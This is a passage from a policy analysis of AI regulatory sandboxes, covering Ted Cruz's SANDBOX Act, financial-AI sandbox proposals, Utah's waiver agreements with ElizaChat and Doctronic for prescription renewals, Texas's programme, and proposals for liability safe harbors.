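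The Manhattan Institute's *Halloween Is Over, but America's Web of Regulations Is Still Scary* cites a figure that better suits R Street's purpose, Deloitte's finding that the average section had gone 19.4 years without an edit. It also repeats Deloitte's example of a 1905 rule about log rolling on a Minnesota river where nobody has rolled logs for 80 years. That rule is certainly obsolete but probably harmless. R Street needs evidence that old rules stop good AI products, and the time since a rule was last edited can't show that.

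The sandbox could show which federal rules obstruct AI companies, because companies would have to name those rules and OSTP would have to report which ones agencies waived and which they refused to waive. Americans for Tax Reform, in endorsements published by the Senate Commerce Committee, said the bill would help "make a list of every dumb rule standing in the way". I think that list is the best thing in the bill, and Congress could ask for it without waiving any rules.

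The bill is less useful for testing whether a rule is needed. The mole app's maker would write its own reports, and nobody would have to compare its patients with similar patients whose app still followed the rule. If the company reported few incidents, the rule might be unnecessary, or the company might not have noticed the missed cancers. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), from the National Taxpayers Union, a free-market group that supports sandboxes, also faults the bill for lacking a proper way to learn from its waivers. Congress could fix this fairly cheaply by requiring an independent evaluation before OSTP recommends a repeal.

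R Street's response also calls federal preemption essential, but the SANDBOX Act does not provide it. The bill only requires OSTP to share information with similar state programmes, accept joint applications and try to harmonize testing. The mole app would still have to comply with every state law on medicine and AI. Without preemption, the bill can do less for R Street's wider aims, but states could keep their own protections while a federal waiver was in force.

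### How much could the government waive?

Public Citizen criticized the bill on the day Cruz introduced it, and its technology advocate J.B. Branch said companies could get "hall passes" from the rules that protect the public. In December 2025, the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups, wrote to congressional leaders that the bill could arguably apply to any law or regulation covering an AI company, including labor, environmental and civil rights protections. In September 2026, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner called the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

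The coalition's wording goes too far, because the bill allows waivers of rules, not laws. But many statutes work through rules, so waiving a rule can leave a statute with little effect. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, for example, makes it illegal to collect children's data in ways that violate FTC regulations. If OSTP waived those regulations for a company, the statute would still apply to that company but would prohibit little. The bill expressly covers rules that Congress ordered agencies to write. The law firm Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* lists financial regulations, FTC consumer rules, export controls and federal contracting rules among those a company might ask to have waived.

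Supporters see this breadth as an advantage. Meta praised a "broad scope" that could help many kinds of business and research, "not just a select few". There is some logic to this, since AI can be used in any industry and nobody can list in advance every rule that might obstruct it. But a broad scope also requires careful review of waiver requests.

### White House power and political favors

The bill would let the director of OSTP, a presidential appointee, overrule agencies that Congress set up to be independent, such as the FTC. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) warned that the administration could favor some companies over others and reward technology executives who donate to Trump. Goodwin similarly argues in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that the bill uses deregulation to give political favors to individual businesses.

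Defenders of the bill can reply that the agency decides first, and that the director may overrule it only after finding that the company has answered the agency's concerns. An appeal is also a useful check on officials who, as Thierer complains, overlook opportunity cost. The Abundance Institute, which supports the bill, welcomed it because it "flips the burden onto regulators". Critics quoted in The American Prospect object to the same feature.

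The bill also lets the director apply for waivers whenever the director thinks they would advance AI in the United States, a power the reply does not cover. If an agency refuses, the director writes a statement answering the agency and then decides the matter. It is hard to see why the person who applied for the waiver should also rule on the refusal.

The bill has some protections against favoritism. OSTP must publish its criteria for judging risk after taking public comment, and its annual report to Congress must name every company that received a waiver. Courts could review an agency's decision, but the bill's list of reviewable decisions omits waivers granted because an agency missed its deadline. If the director applies for a waiver and it is granted, OSTP must publish it, and any company may apply to use it. An ordinary waiver covers only the company that asked for it, so a rival would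 have to go through the full process too. Opening every waiver to all qualified companies would remove much of the opportunity for favoritism.

### Is a sandbox a free pass?

Cruz said it was "NOT a free pass", and added that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI". The first claim is fair, since participants would have duties that other companies do not, and could still face private lawsuits. The second cannot be true of a waived rule. Under its waiver, our mole company could legally skip an FDA notice that a competitor without a waiver could not.

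The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards calls the consumer notice inadequate and objects that agencies must consult industry and technical experts but need not consult the people who would bear the risk. It also says that applicants would drive the risk assessment, which is only partly true because the agency must list the risks too, if it responds in time. The bill's definition of economic damage covers only "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, so it would exclude overcharging by an AI lender, even if thousands of people were affected. The agency could perhaps treat the overcharging as an unfair practice instead.

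The bill's safeguards might be enough for a well-run medical company, since the FDA would probably demand strict terms. They are weakest where an agency has too few staff to answer within 90 days, and the bill provides no money to hire more.

### A stalled bill and a second sandbox

The SANDBOX Act has made no visible progress. In June 2026 the American Institute of Physics' page tracking the bill, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act*, still listed no action beyond its introduction and no cosponsors. Representative Jay Obernolte had said he was working on a House version, according to Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces "Sandbox" Bill/AI Framework*. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Cruz could reintroduce it, but Democrats will then control the Senate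 and its committees. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reports an appetite for heavier AI regulation among members of the new Congress and points to the president's veto as a check on new rules, though a veto cannot create a waiver programme.

A narrower sandbox has got further as part of a cryptocurrency bill, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act). The Senate text would create "AI Innovation Labs" in which financial firms could use AI with relief from federal requirements. The idea also appears in a separate House bill, H.R. 4801. In December 2025, 64 groups opposed that bill because it would let firms seek waivers from civil rights, consumer and investor protection laws, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *AI sandbox bill would lead to lending discrimination, consumer harm* (2025).

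The design differs from Cruz's in two important ways. Financial regulators would approve the exemptions without going through OSTP. The exemptions would cover federal laws as well as regulations, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026). A bank might therefore get relief from a fair-lending statute that the SANDBOX Act could not waive directly. The group argues that the legislation would push regulators to "rubber-stamp" risky projects.

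On July 31, 2026, 78 organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports and the AI Now Institute, asked Senate leaders to reject the provision. Their letter, Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), accepts that AI could cut costs in finance but objects that firms would use it without supervision or enforcement. Days later, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) called the provision another attempt to preempt state AI laws, although relaxing federal rules would not by itself override state ones.

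## State sandboxes and safe harbors, with Utah as the test

Cruz's waiver programme is still only a proposal, but Utah signed its first waiver for an AI company in December 2024. Such state programmes are a small part of Thierer's plan. In his September 2025 testimony, he gave them one sentence, saying that states could use "sandboxes" and "learning labs" to try new approaches in sectors they already regulate.

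In the R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* (October 2024), Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute back a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers. ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* would have each state set up an AI office to look for rules that obstruct AI and for gaps in existing law. The office would also give companies temporary relief from rules. Chilson and Thierer mention that Utah already has a programme offering such relief, but they don't assess it, and R Street has published little else that mentions Utah by name.

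### Utah's office and its learning laboratory

Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the state's Department of Commerce. The office runs a research programme called the "learning laboratory". The office picks a subject, such as AI in mental health, consults experts, and recommends laws to the legislature.

It can also sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes state rules for one company. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), an agreement lets a company use an AI product despite a law that might otherwise prevent this. The agreement can also reduce civil fines or give the company a "cure period" to correct a violation before the state penalizes it.

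Utah combines its sandbox with AI regulation, so if its approach works, R Street can't credit the sandbox alone. The act that created the sandbox also contains AI disclosure rules that the House moratorium would probably have blocked. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 2025 law extended disclosure from regulated occupations to consumer transactions, and the office has since supported laws on deepfakes and on moving personal data between social media platforms.

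### From application to expiry

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out the procedure for healthcare products. A company begins with an informal conversation and a proposal of 2 to 10 pages. If the office is interested, the company writes a second proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, which outside clinical and technical experts review. The office then tries out the product, looks for ways to make it fail, and negotiates the terms.

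To qualify for a waiver in Utah, a company needs the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, a plan to monitor risks, and a product whose benefits to consumers may outweigh those risks. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign, so a reluctant agency can stop a waiver. Cruz's bill, by contrast, would let the White House approve a waiver that an agency had refused.

An agreement lasts up to 12 months. The company sends the office data every month and should publish a report every quarter. By the end of the eleventh month it submits an annual report, in which it may ask for an extension or a change in the law. The office can cancel at any time for any reason. When the agreement ends, the relief stops and the company must follow the old rule again.

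The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), or H.B. 320, changed several of these terms when it took effect on May 6, 2026. It allows two one-year extensions instead of one, so a company can now have three years of relief. It also adds "joint interpretation agreements", in which the state clarifies how a law applies to an AI product, which could help a company whose only problem is an ambiguous rule. Every agreement must now specify what the company will tell consumers and what it will report for the office's audits.

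The same bill removed the office's duty to set benchmarks with participants and assess the outcomes, even though the programme's purpose is to learn. The office says it still approves benchmarks before signing, but the statute no longer requires it. The original act also required companies to report any incident that harmed a consumer, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*. The amended chapter leaves incident reporting requirements to the office's rules and the individual agreements.

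Chris Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, told the Deseret News (2026) that Cruz's SANDBOX Act is "definitely a Utah model". The resemblance is fairly loose, since Cruz's waivers could last much longer than Utah's and would be much harder to revoke.

### ElizaChat and the 30-day cure period

The office signed its first agreement on December 2, 2024, with ElizaChat, which was developing an app for schools to offer teenagers. The app would help teenagers talk through relationships, emotions and personal goals, according to the state's announcement (TechBuzz News, 2024). The legal risk was that these conversations could become therapy, which only licensed professionals may provide.

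Digital Policy Alert's *Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat* summarizes the terms, which required ElizaChat to have a protocol for referring severe cases to a trusted adult. If the app accidentally provided therapy, the company had 30 days to fix the problem.

A cure period makes sense for a missing form, but less so for a chatbot that gives a distressed teenager bad advice, since the harm may come in the first conversation. The rule on trusted adults therefore matters more than the 30-day cure period. None of the later news releases listed by the Utah Department of Commerce includes results from the app, so the first agreement has added little to the public evidence.

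### Doctronic and prescription renewals

The office has published much more about Doctronic, whose AI chatbot renews existing prescriptions. Patients began using it in January 2026. The state relaxed its rules on professional licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. The program originally covered 192 drugs. The AI may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

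The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) grants narrow relief. Only the state's licensing division gives up any of its remedies, and injured patients can still sue. Before discussing a renewal, the chatbot must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data, and where to complain. Patients must acknowledge the notice before they continue, whereas Cruz's bill would require only a notice on a website. Each month Doctronic reports how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it knows of.

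In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal. If the results are good enough, the office can let the AI send renewals straight to a pharmacist. Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total to reach the next phase. It now needs 250 within each group of medications. This is an improvement because easy renewals in one group no longer count towards another.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that there had been no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities when they attacked the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

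ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* gives figures that the state released later. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9 percent, or about six of every 100 requests. Doctors also thought that 31 percent of the referrals were overcautious.

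Utah requires Legion Health, whose chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98 percent agreement over its first 250 requests, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Doctronic's 91 percent would fall well short of that if the state counts agreement in the same way. But the office reported in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another. If so, some of the 9 percent disagreement may reflect ordinary differences of opinion between doctors, and two doctors might not reach 98 percent agreement either.

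### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter to the state, the board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to check for side effects and may need to adjust the dose. Eleven members asked the state to halt the pilot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, pointed out that the drug list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

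Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the same newspaper that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. That is the strongest criticism of the pilot, though the lack of data was much less dangerous because doctors checked every renewal. Utah also can't waive federal law, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

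The state responded by removing two drugs from the list, flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a barbiturate. The medical board now has a working group that sees new proposals, and outside evaluators will vet them too. Utah learned a good deal about supervising medical AI, but partly because the doctors it had left out complained.

### Which laws changed?

Utah has signed agreements with at least seven companies. According to the National Law Review, the first three were ElizaChat; Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions; and Doctronic. The office's FAQ adds Legion Health and August AI, which also handle refills; Nolla Health, which treats acne; and Expect Fitness, which provides physical therapy exercises. In October 2026 the office signed further contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements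 could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

The clearest legislative result of the office's work is H.B. 452, a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. It restricts the sale of users' data, restricts advertising based on their conversations, and gives legal protection to developers who follow best practices. Utah Policy's *Utah Paves the Way in AI Governance* traces these provisions to the office's recommendations. But the office had sent its mental health recommendations to legislators before it announced the ElizaChat agreement. It had learned by studying the subject and consulting people, without waiving any rules.

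The prescription pilots may lead to a new law. On November 24, 2026, the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft language for the 2027 session, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. Assistive systems advise a clinician, who makes the decision. Directive systems act before a clinician reviews the case, but follow an approved written protocol. Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Chilson and Thierer expect a sandbox to help a state find out which rules it doesn't need. Utah's sandbox has so far led to new draft rules specifically for AI, though these might also open a permanent route to market.

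### Do sandboxes teach regulators anything?

The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the Doctronic pilot can reveal which steps in renewing a prescription protect patients and which only cause delay. The pilot could do this in principle, but the published figures come from a phase in which doctors still approved every renewal, so they don't show what happens when prescriptions are renewed without a doctor's approval.

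Like the waivers in Cruz's bill, the pilot lacks a comparison group. To find out whether the AI helps, the state would need to count missed doses, side effects and hospital visits among Doctronic's patients and among similar patients who renewed through a clinic. Agreement with a doctor is a useful safety check, but it doesn't show whether patients do better. Serious side effects may also be too rare to appear in a few hundred renewals.

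Self-selection is another problem. Companies choose to apply, and the office picks the ones it trusts, so good results from seven careful firms may not carry over to an eighth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) supports the programme but warns of preferential treatment and doubts that Utah can keep negotiating waivers one company at a time. It suggests instead granting waivers to any product that meets a set performance standard. The office's slides to the medical board mention about 40 new proposals, so the office may have to make a similar change.

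At least ten states created sandboxes for financial technology, but most struggled to attract applicants and several had admitted none by late 2021, according to the National Taxpayers Union. Britain's sandbox had admitted more than 100 firms by then.

Supporters often cite Britain as proof that sandboxes work. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, says that firms in the British sandbox found it much easier to raise money while consumer protections stayed in place. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering, relative to firms that had not entered. This is much better evidence than anything from Utah because it has a comparison group, but it measures a benefit to the firms. Investors may have taken admission as a sign of quality, and the result doesn't show whether any rule was unnecessary.

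Texas will offer another test. Its sandbox gives companies three years, with a possible extension, during which neither state agencies nor the attorney general can punish them for breaking a waived rule. Companies report every quarter, and the Department of Information Resources must report to the legislature each year on how the systems performed and which rules to change. The longer period should produce more data, but it also leaves a bad waiver in place longer unless the state removes the company from the sandbox.

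### Three kinds of safe harbor

Utah's reduced fines and cure periods are a limited safe harbor, because they protect a company only from the state. In the prescription pilots, a licensed physician's name is on every renewal, and the company must insure against AI errors or set aside money to pay for them.

In *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Kevin Frazier, Thierer's frequent co-author, proposes much broader protection. Congress would shield AI companies from other states' laws if they joined a federal sandbox, or a state sandbox that met certain standards. He argues that companies usually follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so a waiver from Utah helps them little while California's rules still apply. That is a fair point about products sold nationwide, but Utah's officials would then be taking risks on behalf of Californians,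 who can't vote them out. States might also compete to offer the easiest terms, so much would depend on the standards Congress set.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a different exchange in 2025. Developers of frontier models could choose to have a government-licensed private body certify their safety practices. In return, they would be protected from tort suits (claims for compensation) over customers' misuse of their models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the criminal but probably not the developer.

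The usual objection to all such protections is that a company takes less care when others bear the consequences of its mistakes. This objection applies only weakly to Utah, where patients can sue and the state can end an agreement immediately. It is more serious for Ball's plan, which replaces the threat of a lawsuit with the judgment of a certifier. Developers would choose and pay their certifiers, and might prefer lenient ones. Ball answers that the government could revoke a careless certifier's license, but the government would first have to discover the problem.

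Of the three designs, Thierer has clearly endorsed Utah's, through the ALEC bill. His September 2025 testimony did not mention Ball's plan, which would fit awkwardly with his reliance on negligence suits to deal with harm.

### Utah's own frontier bill

In 2026 Utah also considered the kind of law that Thierer wants Congress to preempt. H.B. 286, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier model developers to publish plans to manage serious risks and protect children. The White House opposed it, and the legislature adjourned in March without passing it.
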